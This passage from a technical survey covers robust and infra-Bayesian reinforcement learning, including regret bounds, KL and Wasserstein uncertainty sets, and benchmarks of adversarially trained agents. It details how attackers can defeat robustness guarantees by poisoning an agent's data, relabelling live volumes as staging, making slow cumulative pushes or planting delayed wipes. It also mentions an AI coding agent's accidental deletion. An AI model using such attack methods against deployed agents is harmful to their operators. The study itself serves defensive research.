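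The theory measures learning by regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines regret for repeated choices among actions, or "arms", when an adversary picks each outcome distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis but not the adversary's moves. Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight is more familiar but too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

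Under this measure, Appel and Kosoy prove that agents can learn at close to the usual speed. For linear problems with hypotheses of dimension Z, their bound on regret after T rounds grows roughly as Z·√T, compared with Z²·√T in Kosoy's earlier work. For a problem with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the bound grows roughly as √(H²·S³·A·T), while the best previous bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Halving the bound on average regret per episode therefore takes about four times as many episodes, instead of eight times as many.

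The method for finite lists of hypotheses works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor profits whenever the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's set. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning. The predictions must therefore come to fall within the set of every true hypothesis, and they cannot keep overestimating rewards.

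Appel and Kosoy do not say how to run their algorithms efficiently. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for one case, with regret of about √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In this case, arms and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations that satisfy a technical condition. Their first algorithm had regret of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, reduced the regret to about √T.

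The problem becomes NP-hard with a small change, either if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of results, or if the arms form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning is hard even though an agent that knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best arm.

The way these agents explore is the greater obstacle to preventing unprecedented harm. Kosoy and Pathak's learner assumes the worst within a hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Their first version plays any arm for which its current estimate allows no possible outcome, to learn about that arm. An agent that did this with storage volumes would soon delete one. The regret bound permits this because one terrible round hardly affects an average over a million, and because each episode in Appel and Kosoy's setting starts afresh.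 Where actions are irreversible, such a learner would need something like a mentor. Kosoy described an agent with a mentor in 2019, but it was an ordinary Bayesian that needed its finite list of models to include the true one.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind and compared it with Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When they gave both kinds of agent the same single set of probabilities, the agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

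In one test, arm 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4 per step. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picked arm 1 could lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one pair of extreme probabilities, and only one of the four possible pairs (0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2) favours arm 1. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2.

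The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. The agent left the second box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The test closest to the question of harm has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The reported figures imply about 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of this catastrophe per pull of the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. It judges each arm by the worse of the two possibilities, risky or not. The results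 below are for agents that always pick the arm they currently value most.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The tradeoff was a median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's in mostly safe worlds. The agent learned which arm gave higher rewards and then avoided that arm for almost the whole run.

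A less extreme prior would have protected the Bayesian agent too. If a pull of the trap arm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, the arm's higher usual reward stops being worth the risk once the agent assigns a probability of more than about 4% to the world being risky. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a confident, wrong prior more clearly than it shows a need for sets of distributions. The designers had also included the trap in the agent's hypotheses, and a catastrophe lowered the score without ending the run. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions, where an action can close off later options, to future work.

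## What does the guarantee promise when a real adversary picks the conditions?

So far nature has been only a device for calculation, but some agents will face a person who actually chooses the conditions, for example by planting a misleading file or editing the data an agent learns from. The multiplier rule offers some protection against such a person, and the amount follows from the rule's definition.

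An action's robust value V is the lowest total that nature can reach once its penalty counts in the agent's favour. No distribution Q can bring E_Q[u] + theta·KL(Q, P) below V, so

E_Q[u] ≥ V − theta · KL(Q, P)

This performance bound guarantees that the action's average payoff is at least V when the real conditions match P. That minimum falls by theta for every nat of divergence between P and the real conditions.

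The risky action from the worked example, which yields +10 but has a 1% chance of −100, has a robust value of 6.1 at theta 50. If the real chance of disaster is 5%, the divergence is 0.041 nats and the floor is about 4.1, below the true average of 4.5. The floor equals the true average only when the real conditions match the worst-case distribution W, which at this theta has an 8.4% chance of disaster.

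Every action has such a floor, whichever rule picked it. At a given theta, all the floors drop at the same rate as the divergence grows, so the action with the highest robust value has the highest floor at every divergence. Andrews and colleagues make the same point about estimators, that choosing one by the robust criterion minimises an upper limit on expected loss.

Theta sets how steeply the guaranteed floor falls as the model gets worse. Hansen and Sargent describe a robust rule as one that lowers the maximum rate at which results can deteriorate as model error grows. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems*, which covers quantum controllers, calls this slope a "robustness gain" that the engineer wants as small as possible. But a floor with a gentler slope also starts lower. For the risky action, the floor at theta 100 starts at 8.0 and falls below the theta-50 floor once the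 divergence passes about 0.04 nats. Both floors are valid because the inequality holds for every theta. At a divergence of eta, the highest floor across all values of theta is the action's value under the budget rule.

The bound covers only the average. In any single run, the risky action can still lose 100.

### Chance and malice

The derivation does not depend on where Q came from. A divergence of 0.041 nats gives the same floor whether ageing hardware or sabotage caused it, because the floor is calculated for the worst distribution at that divergence.

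The floor also holds against an adaptive attacker who studies the finished agent before choosing Q, because nature also chooses its distribution after seeing the action. An attacker whose aim isn't to hurt the agent will usually do less damage than nature would at the same divergence. This is true only of damage that the payoff u includes. If the designer left the theft of customer records out of u, an attacker can steal them without lowering the agent's payoff.

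Malice changes the likely size of the divergence. Past data limit honest errors, which is why a designer can set theta by detection error, but they don't limit what an attacker will do. Divergence, measured in nats, reflects how quickly data would reveal a change, which has little to do with how hard the change is to make. For example, one well-written email might make a one-in-a-million event likely.

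### Events the model treats as impossible or very rare

If an attacker causes an event to which P assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee provides no floor. An attacker could, for example, deliberately plant a misleading folder pointer like the ones that were there by chance in the Claude Code accident.

A change can be infinitely far from P without involving a new kind of event. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies systems that move continuously under random shocks. In these systems, a finite divergence allows changes to the average direction of movement but not to the size of the random fluctuations, because a continuous record, however short, would reveal a change in their size. With separate observations, the divergence from such a change is finite but grows with the number of observations. Doubling the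 variance of a normal shock adds about 0.15 nats per observation, or 150 nats over a thousand observations. An attacker who makes a drone's wind gustier without changing its average direction therefore moves conditions very far from P, even if the drone's engineers would call the change modest.

For very rare events, the floor exists but may be worthless. Suppose an action pays +10, except for a one-in-a-million chance of −100. At theta 20 the rule values it at 9.995, so doubt has almost no effect on the choice. An attacker who raises the chance of disaster to one half moves the world about 6.2 nats from P. The floor then falls to about −114, below the worst possible outcome of −100.

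The table shows the same attack at theta 20 on actions with other chances of disaster. The true average after the attack is −45 in every row.

| Chance of disaster under P | Robust value | Divergence after the attack (nats) | Floor after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −14.7 | 1.6 | −47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 3.9 | −69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.995 | 6.2 | −114 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | almost 10 | 9.7 | −183 |

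In the top row, the floor is close to the truth, and an agent with a safe alternative worth 5 would have refused the action anyway. In the other rows, the same agent accepts the action.

Nature multiplies the odds of a disaster by exp(L/theta), where L is the gap between the disaster's payoff and the usual one. As a rule of thumb, a disaster of probability p therefore has a large effect on the agent's valuation only when L/theta exceeds about log(1/p). Here L is 110 and p is one in a million, so log(1/p) is 13.8 and theta has to fall to about 8 before the disaster has that effect. At that theta, the agent also values a fair coin that pays 0 or 20 at only 4.9, although the coin's average payoff is 10.

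The budget rule has the same problem in another form. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that making an outcome of probability p certain takes log(1/p) nats. If an agent samples 1,000 next states from its model, picking the worst one every time takes 6.9 nats. They conclude that training against the worst sample is too pessimistic for a smaller budget, and they use the exponential reweighting instead. That choice is right for a designer who believes in the budget, but an attacker who can arrange the worst outcome doesn't have to stay within it.

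Other measures of divergence handle rare events better. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, explain that the KL bound is not useful for them and derive bounds from Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the ratio Q/P. With the square of the ratio, their result for any event A becomes

Q(A) ≤ √( P(A) · E_P[(Q/P)²] )

If the average squared ratio is 4, a one-in-a-million event can have a probability of at most 0.2% under Q. The KL divergence of such a Q can be as high as 1.4 nats, and a KL budget of that size would let the same event reach about 13%. So a designer who can justify a limit on the average squared ratio gets a far better guarantee for rare events. But the guarantee improves because the limit excludes attacks like the one that raises the probability of disaster to 50%, which has an average squared ratio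 of 250,000.

### Letting nature create new outcomes

Wasserstein sets, which RATTL uses, deal with impossible events more directly. They limit the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves, so nature can reach an outcome that P rules out if it lies near one that P allows. The usual construction, described in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), puts a ball of fixed radius around the reference model's prediction for each state and action.

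Suppose an action is worth +10 for certain under P, and a disaster worth −100 lies at distance 1. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.05, up to 5% of the probability can move to the disaster, which lowers the action's worst-case value to 4.5. Any KL ball would leave it at 10. In a numerical comparison, Ganguly and Křetínský increased the loss from 50 to 1,000 for a disaster that P ruled out. The KL-based risk measure did not change, while the Wasserstein one rose by 807.5.

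According to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any outcome at a finite distance, though that probability may be very small. If the disaster in the example lies at distance 100 instead of 1, nature can move only 0.05% of the probability there.

The guarantee therefore depends on the distances between outcomes, which the designer has to supply. Deleting a temporary folder and deleting the live files next to it might be close if distance measures position in the directory, but very far apart if it measures consequences. An attacker will look for a disaster that is easy to cause but distant on the designer's scale. The designer must also have included that disaster among the possible outcomes.

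The likelihood sets from the previous section also allow new outcomes, but more crudely. In the comparisons from *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), the worst-case distributions from likelihood sets were split into disconnected pieces, while those from Wasserstein sets had smooth tails.

Wasserstein sets can make an agent much more pessimistic about ordinary risks. Ganguly and Křetínský use a standard inequality to show that a KL ball of radius rho always fits inside a Wasserstein ball of radius D·√(rho/2), where D is the largest distance between outcomes. If this inequality is used to choose the radius, a Wasserstein ball that covers a KL budget of 0.11 nats must allow about 23% of the probability to move from success to disaster. For the action with a 1% chance of disaster, that lowers the worst-case average from 0.8 to about −17.

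*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses this pessimism by adding a KL term to the Wasserstein distance, so that the worst-case distribution can no longer concentrate on rare extremes. This helps when the extremes are accidents. But it also brings back the original gap, because the KL term is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome the reference distribution rules out. Any finite limit on the combined measure therefore excludes those outcomes.

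A designer can instead restrict nature to changing only what an attacker could change. The constrained multiplier rule does this by holding trusted quantities fixed, such as a known hardware fault rate. But Andrews and colleagues' bound includes the penalty, which is infinite for any distribution that changes a trusted quantity. An attacker who raises the hardware fault rate by overheating the disks therefore leaves the agent with no guaranteed minimum performance. Before trusting a quantity, the designer needs to know who can change it as well as how accurately it has been measured.

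### Small pushes that add up

An attacker who acts at every step can stay close to P at each step and still end up far from P over the whole history. The divergence of a whole history is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats after 1,000 steps.

Suppose P describes a quantity that moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. A push of 0.14 per step adds 0.01 nats of divergence from P each time and is very hard to detect in any single movement. Over 1,000 steps, the push shifts the quantity by about 141. Under P, the standard deviation of the total is only 32, and the chance of the quantity moving at least 141 in that direction is about 4 in a million.

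How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how the payoffs arrive. At theta 20, a divergence of ten nats lowers the floor by 200. An agent that earns about 10 at every step loses 2% of its guaranteed total. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) gives a long-run form of the problem that suits such an agent, with a limit on the average divergence per step and a worst case for the average cost per step. But if the whole history ends in one payoff between −100 and +10, lowering the floor by 200 puts it below the worst possible payoff, so it guarantees nothing useful.

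Discounting hides the problem without removing it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a push of 0.01 nats at every step, continued forever, totals about one discounted nat. Hansen and colleagues chose a discounted measure partly for this reason. It lets the agent keep guarding against models that an infinite record would rule out but a finite one might not, so its doubt need not fade. But the resulting floor applies to discounted payoffs. At step 500, a loss of 100 counts as less than 1, and an attacker can cause it while barely lowering the floor. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance that a database will survive until step 500.

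The attacker leaves evidence. After 300 steps, a monitor that knew which push to look for would have about 3 nats of evidence on average, or odds of roughly 20 to one that something is wrong. The multiplier rule with a fixed theta doesn't collect this evidence.

### Linking one step to another

Kim and Sreenath's method, like some others, gives nature a fresh budget for every state and action. If that budget is at least 0.01 nats, the slow push stays within it at every step, and the worst-case value holds however long the attack lasts. The drawback is that nature can also use its full budget everywhere at once.

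*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to illustrate the excess. Separate limits on each state's error form a box, while a single limit on the combined error forms a ball. In two dimensions, the ball fills 79% of the smallest box that contains it, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25%. Nearly all the rest of the box lies towards the corners, where many errors are large at once. A planner that must guard against the errors in the corners prepares mostly for combinations that independent faults would hardly ever produce.

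Linked sets rule out the corners because a larger distortion in one place leaves less for the others. Planning with general linked sets is NP-hard. Evaluating a fixed policy is also hard in general, but Kumar and colleagues show that this hardness result does not carry over to balls defined by L_p norms, which are common measures of distance. They treat the ball as a collection of boxes, each dividing the total distortion budget differently among the states and actions. Standard methods apply to each division, and nature then picks the most damaging one. Broadly, nature does the most damage by putting the budget on states that the agent visits often and where the possible next states differ widely in value.

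An earlier method, Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, also links the errors allowed in different transitions. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* explains that this method limits the expected Wasserstein distance from the reference model, so large errors in some transitions must be offset by small errors in others.

The opposite approach is to enlarge a linked set until it splits into separate steps. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed such an enlargement for max-min decision makers. Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that it can make the decision problem degenerate when the decision maker also fears misspecification. A KL budget shows how this might happen. If nature has 10 nats for 1,000 steps, it could use all 10 at any one step. Separate limits that permit every such plan must allow at least 10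 nats at each step, or 10,000 in total.

A linked set protects against an attacker only if the reason for the link still holds under attack. Two disks in different buildings seldom fail on the same night by chance, so a linked set may leave that case out. But somebody with the administrator's password can make both fail together, and the agent then faces the corner of the box that the set excluded.

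### Attackers who see the action or remember the past

Randomising can protect an agent, but only if the attacker acts before the random choice is made. Suppose one of two servers is always down, each is equally likely to be down under P, and the agent earns 10 for reaching the working one. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average, whichever server an attacker has already disabled. If the attacker sees the toss and then disables the chosen server, the agent earns nothing. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats in both cases, so it cannot be used alone to distinguish the harmless attack from the harmful one in this example.

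A designer who lets nature distort only the servers will calculate a robust value of 5 at every theta, but the attacker who sees the coin will push the actual value below 5. If nature's choice may also depend on the coin, the value at theta 20 is 4.4, which is a valid bound, but the agent then gains nothing by randomising. The multi-step version of the multiplier rule already uses this more cautious assumption, since nature distorts the next state after the agent has acted. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) also defines adversaries that see the current state and action, some with memory and some without.

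Memory helps an attacker when the agent relies on the conditions staying the same. If one server is permanently down, the agent can pick a server, switch if it fails, and lose at most 10 in total. But an attacker who remembers the agent's choices can move the fault to whichever server the agent is about to use, so an agent with a predictable switching rule earns nothing. The agent would do better to toss a coin at every step instead of learning, provided that the attacker can't see the result before placing the fault.

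Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it matters what information the agent and nature can each use. They gave each side a rule based on the whole history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. If nature has a separate set of distributions for every state and action, the same step-by-step calculation finds the robust value in all nine pairings, so memory gives an attacker no advantage that the agent hasn't already allowed for.

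The calculation can fail if nature's choices for different actions in the same state are linked. In the counterexamples from Wang, Si and colleagues, agents learn something about a fixed opponent by acting strategically, as the agent with the two servers does. So linking again improves performance by assuming something about the attacker. Wang, Si and colleagues recommend an adversary with a full history when the real system has hidden variables that the simulator lacks.

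Even then, the guarantee requires each step's distortion to stay inside the set. An intruder might install a program at step 10 that wipes the disk at step 500, and everything the agent observes could look normal until the wipe. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a wipe at step 500 and the program is certain to run, the distortion at that step alone is 13.8 nats.

### Corrupting what the agent knows

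All of these attacks change the world and leave the agent's knowledge alone. An attacker may find it easier to change the knowledge.

The bound measures divergence from whatever model the agent holds, so it remains true after an attacker has tampered with the data behind P, but the floor is then calculated from the corrupted model. If someone deletes most of the recorded disasters, so that a 1% chance looks like 1 in 10,000, an agent with theta at 20 values the risky action at 9.5 instead of −14.7 and accepts a gamble it would have refused. An attacker who then raises the real chance to one half brings the average payoff down to −45. If the attacker deletes every record of a disaster, and the agent's model assigns zero probability to anything missing from the data, the true world's divergence from P is infinite even if the attacker does nothing else.

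False observations have a similar effect. An attacker might relabel a live storage volume as staging. The agent's model of deleting a staging volume may be accurate, but it is the wrong model for this volume. Doubt about how staging volumes behave does not protect the agent unless its model of a deletion includes the possibility that the label is false.

An adversary can also target the agent's estimates of value. In continuous-time robust control, the worst-case disturbance is proportional to the slope of the value function, which measures how much a small change of state would reduce value. Qi (2025) observes in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* that the standard theory assumes this slope is known exactly, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually estimates it with a neural network.

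An error in the slope has a more than proportional effect on the penalty for doubt. With shocks of standard deviation 1, that penalty is the slope squared divided by 2·theta per unit of time. If the true slope is 10 but the agent estimates 2, then at theta 20 it subtracts 0.1 when it should subtract 2.5. The number it calculates is then no longer a floor, even if its model of the world is exactly right.

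Qi lets nature distort the slope as well, within a fixed distance. For small distortions, the extra penalty is that distance multiplied by the speed at which the system would drift under nature's worst push. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid moving fast while it is unsure which direction is dangerous. In the standard problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the best response is a fixed multiple of the state. That result relies on a quadratic value function, and Qi proves that even slight uncertainty about the slope makes the value function non-quadratic. In experiments, Qi's learning algorithm based on the idea made training more stable.

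The guarantee covers estimation errors up to the size the designer chose. An attacker who can alter the reward signal during training may be able to make the slope wrong by any amount, or reverse its sign, so that the agent mistakes a step towards disaster for an improvement.

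## Do robustly trained agents withstand attackers that adapt to them?

Some robustly trained agents withstand adaptive attackers, as long as the attacker stays within limits the designers chose in advance. Others lose nearly all their performance when an attacker is trained specifically against them. The guarantee in the previous section came from a formula, but nobody can compute the exact worst case for a neural network controlling a walking robot or a drone. Researchers therefore approximate it, often by training a second agent to play the imagined opponent.

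### From an imagined opponent to a trained one

Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. An adversary disturbs the simulated world while the agent works in it, for example by pushing a walking robot, and receives −5 whenever the agent receives a reward of 5. The two train in turns, with one frozen while the other learns. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat RARL as the standard example of its kind. Later methods kept the alternating training but gave the adversary other powers. In SA-ATLA, for example, it falsifies what the agent observes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, note that training this second agent roughly doubles the computation required.

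A trained adversary may never find the worst disturbance, so the agent's true worst-case score may be well below the score it reaches in training. The multiplier rule errs on the safer side because it gives a floor for the score. Training the agent and adversary in turns can also cycle without settling. A robot that learns to brace against pushes from the left may become easy to topple from the right, so the adversary switches sides, and the robot then loses its ability to handle pushes from the left.

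RARL also limits the adversary differently, by capping the size of its push without penalizing pushes below the cap. This makes it a max-min rule with no KL penalty. The two kinds of limit can allow pushes of very different sizes. If the agent's model includes random shocks with a standard deviation of 1, a steady push of 2 adds 2 nats of divergence at every step, far more than an agent whose theta came from past data would guard against.

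Many simulators have no random shocks, so every push, however gentle, has infinite divergence. The multiplier rule would therefore treat such a simulator as exactly right, whereas an adversary whose force is capped can still push.

### A training method built on the KL divergence

Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), is much closer to the multiplier rule. They argue that training against an adversary or a few altered simulators may miss the worst distribution, which could lie between the ones the agent has encountered. RAPO follows the budget rule and uses its Lagrange formula, so it only has to find theta. Solving for theta at every step would be slow, so a small neural network learns to predict it from the state and action.

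Errors in predicting theta are fairly harmless. A wrong theta still gives a valid lower bound on the value, so it only makes the agent too pessimistic, and the error in the value grows with the square of the error in theta. The agent can still be too optimistic if its samples miss a rare disaster.

Kim and Sreenath run a group of deterministic simulators with different masses, friction and other properties, and treat their different predictions as the possible next states to reweight. A second reweighting favours the simulators in which the current agent does badly. Suppose a robot's future is worth 100 in a simulator with a light body, 90 with a normal one and 60 with a heavy one, with all three weighted equally at first. At theta 20, their weights become 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent then learns mostly from the heavy body but still learns from the other two.

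In the main test, a simulated two-legged walker trained with physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values. Kim and Sreenath then varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. Inside the training range, RAPO scored about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Outside it, PPO's score collapsed, while RAPO's declined only modestly.

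They also trained a simulated drone to carry a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to half a metre long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a one-metre cable and random disturbances up to twice as strong as in training. The table shows the typical distance between the load and its intended path.

| Training method | Error inside the training range | Error outside it | Crashes outside it |
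|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with randomly varied physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst simulations | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance inside the range. Drones trained with RARL crashed about twice as often as those trained with plain random variation, even though RARL uses a trained adversary. The errors include only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they are. The crash rates come from few flights, 20 according to Kim and Sreenath. A drone with a true crash rate of 12% would complete 20 flights without a crash about 8% of the time.

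The KL guarantee doesn't explain the results outside the range. If no simulator in the group predicts how a body 1.5 times as heavy as normal will move, the guarantee sets no minimum performance for that body. The walker coped anyway, probably because practice on the hardest permitted bodies carried over to harder ones. An attacker could look for a condition where that practice doesn't carry over. Kim and Sreenath tested only altered physics and random disturbances, and didn't train an attacker against the finished agent.

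RAPO's drone was cautious in at most the first of the four senses. It swung the load less and fewer of its flights ended in disaster, but it did not fly less or hand over control when the load was unfamiliar.

### How strong should the attacks in training be?

An adversary that is too strong can ruin training, because a robot that falls over whatever it does gets no reward to learn from. If the adversary is too weak, the robot learns nothing new. Schott and colleagues argue that no fixed strength avoids both problems, because the same disturbance matters more in some places than in others. A robot can recover from a hard shove on open ground, but the same shove on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible, however much the robot has practiced.

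A small grid world illustrates the danger of planning for the worst case. It has one rewarding goal and several squares that end the run with a penalty. An ordinary planner walks to the goal, but a planner that assumes the worst at every step, within a fairly wide set of possible disturbances, avoids the path to the goal altogether. This planner is cautious in the sense that it acts less, which makes it useless for the task.

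Schott and colleagues propose "reward-preserving" attacks, which weaken wherever they would otherwise make the task hopeless. Suppose the best possible agent could earn 100 from some position without an attack and 20 under the worst permitted one. A setting called alpha determines what fraction of that difference an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to earn. With alpha at 0.6, the agent must be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80, or 68.

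This also determines how much an agent gives up for safety. When the attacks push values down close to that limit, the agent ranks its options roughly by alpha times their normal value plus (1 − alpha) times their worst-case value. Suppose a bridge is worth 100 normally and 20 at worst, and a detour is worth 90 normally and 40 at worst. At alpha 0.6, the bridge scores 68 and the detour 70, so the agent takes the detour. At alpha 0.7, the bridge scores 76 and the detour 75, so it takes the bridge. If the worst permitted attack destroys all reward everywhere, every worst case is equal and the agent keeps its original preferences. It may learn to recover better from disturbances, but it has no reason to choose a safer route.

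The experiments with neural networks used one task, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and attacks on what the runner observes. Schott and colleagues started from an agent with 20 million steps of ordinary training and gave it 30 million more under attack. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training against randomly chosen strengths gave broader protection, and training against reward-preserving attacks worked better still, with the best results at an alpha of 0.6. In the main comparison, the agent trained with that alpha outscored the random-strength agents at every attack strength and when there was no attack. In some further tests, agents trained at one strength slightly outscored it at that strength.

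A finding from one task and three training runs per setting is suggestive at best. Schott and colleagues also used simple attacks. The main one uses the gradients of an agent's networks to find the small change in an observation that would most reduce the estimated value of its next action. It does not learn to plan ahead, for instance by letting the runner take a good step now to make it fall later. They trained no attacker that could do this against the finished runner. They measured success by score, so the experiment provides little evidence about caution. The detour in the bridge example is a prediction of the theory, and they have yet to test that prediction with learned agents that face attacks on the world itself.

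### Attackers trained against the finished agent

The hardest test in this group is from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026). The researchers trained 2,328 attackers for each of eight robust training methods on each of three simulated walking or hopping tasks. Every attacker learned against an agent that had finished training and could no longer adapt. The attackers altered the agent's observations, changing each number by at most 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for a one-legged hopper and 0.05 for a two-legged walker.

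The tests used three kinds of attacker. One learns to estimate the value of the agent's actions and uses the estimate to choose harmful observations. Another learns by reinforcement to output false observations directly. The third learns which action would hurt the agent most, then searches for a small change in the observation that will make the agent take that action.

Andam and colleagues trained so many attackers because an attacker's strength depends heavily on its settings. In their paper on importance sampling, they found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one type of agent are often ineffective against another. Earlier studies typically tried between 30 and 200 attackers, so an agent could look robust only because nobody had found the right settings. Attacking one method on one task took about 1,400 hours of processor time, which most developers would probably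 hesitate to use on a routine test.

The eight methods add a robustness term to the training objective instead of training an adversary alongside the agent. SA-Reg penalises the agent if a small change in the observation would change its action a lot. Radial trains the agent on a pessimistic estimate of how it would act under attack. WocaR-RL favours actions that would still have a high value under attack. In most published work, the designer picks a fixed weight for the extra term. Andam and colleagues also tested new versions, whose names begin with RaC, that raise the weight when the estimated loss from an attack exceeds a tolerance and lower it otherwise. The fixed weight corresponds to a fixed theta, and the tolerance corresponds to a fixed budget.

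The table shows selected results. The last column gives the lowest score across the three kinds of attacker, and that score as a share of the normal score.

| Task | Method | Score without attack | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL alone | 5,666 | −89 (nothing kept) |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 (96%) |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,129 (32%) |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,487 (57%) |
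| Walker | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 (7%) |
| Walker | WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,800 | 4,444 (93%) |
| Walker | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 (83%) |

All of these agents had robust training, yet two of them lost almost all of their score under attack. The most robust agent differed from task to task, and in Hopper even the best one lost more than 40% of its score. An agent's score without attack was a poor predictor of its score under attack, since the highest-scoring walker in this selection was the one whose score collapsed.

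Adding SA-Reg's penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the score under every attack on every task. Andam and colleagues explain this with new upper bounds on how much an attack can lower the score, each of which contains SA-Reg's penalty. An agent that chooses actions with a good worst case is still vulnerable if a slightly false observation can make it choose a completely different action. The full WocaR-RL method, as originally proposed, included a similar penalty, so the combined version is closer to that method.

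The bounds explain the design but guarantee very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, SA-Reg's bound on the loss is 20,000 times the largest one-step reward, multiplied by the average share of action probability that the attacker can shift. No attack can cause a loss of more than 200 times the largest one-step reward, so the bound is informative only if that share is below 1%. The training procedure also drops some terms and rescales others. In HalfCheetah, tightening RaC-Radial's tolerance from 20% to 10% reduced its score under one kind of attack from 4,680 to 888, although a designer would want a stricter limit to raise the score.

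Two features of the test make the agents look safer than they may be. Andam and colleagues trained several agents per method, attacked the promising ones and reported whichever did best under attack, so another agent trained the same way would probably do worse. The scores are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so an agent that fell over in a fifth of its runs could score the same as one that never fell. RaC-Radial's walker scored higher than the other robust walker in the table, WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, but its results varied far more. Under the second kind of attack, their standard deviation was about 1,800, compared with about 180 for WocaR-RL with SA-Reg.

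That low spread is the closest these agents came to caution. In practice, SA-Reg uses a KL divergence to compare the agent's actions under true and false observations, not to compare world models. It makes the agent behave steadily without making it suspect that an observation is false. The tasks reward forward movement and have no human to consult, so an agent that stopped to ask for help could only have lost points.

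The result also applies only to false observations within the cap. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute part of robust agents' weakness to designers preparing them for only one type of disruption. An agent that reacts steadily to slightly wrong sensor readings may still fall when someone pushes it.

### Attacks on agents with learned world models

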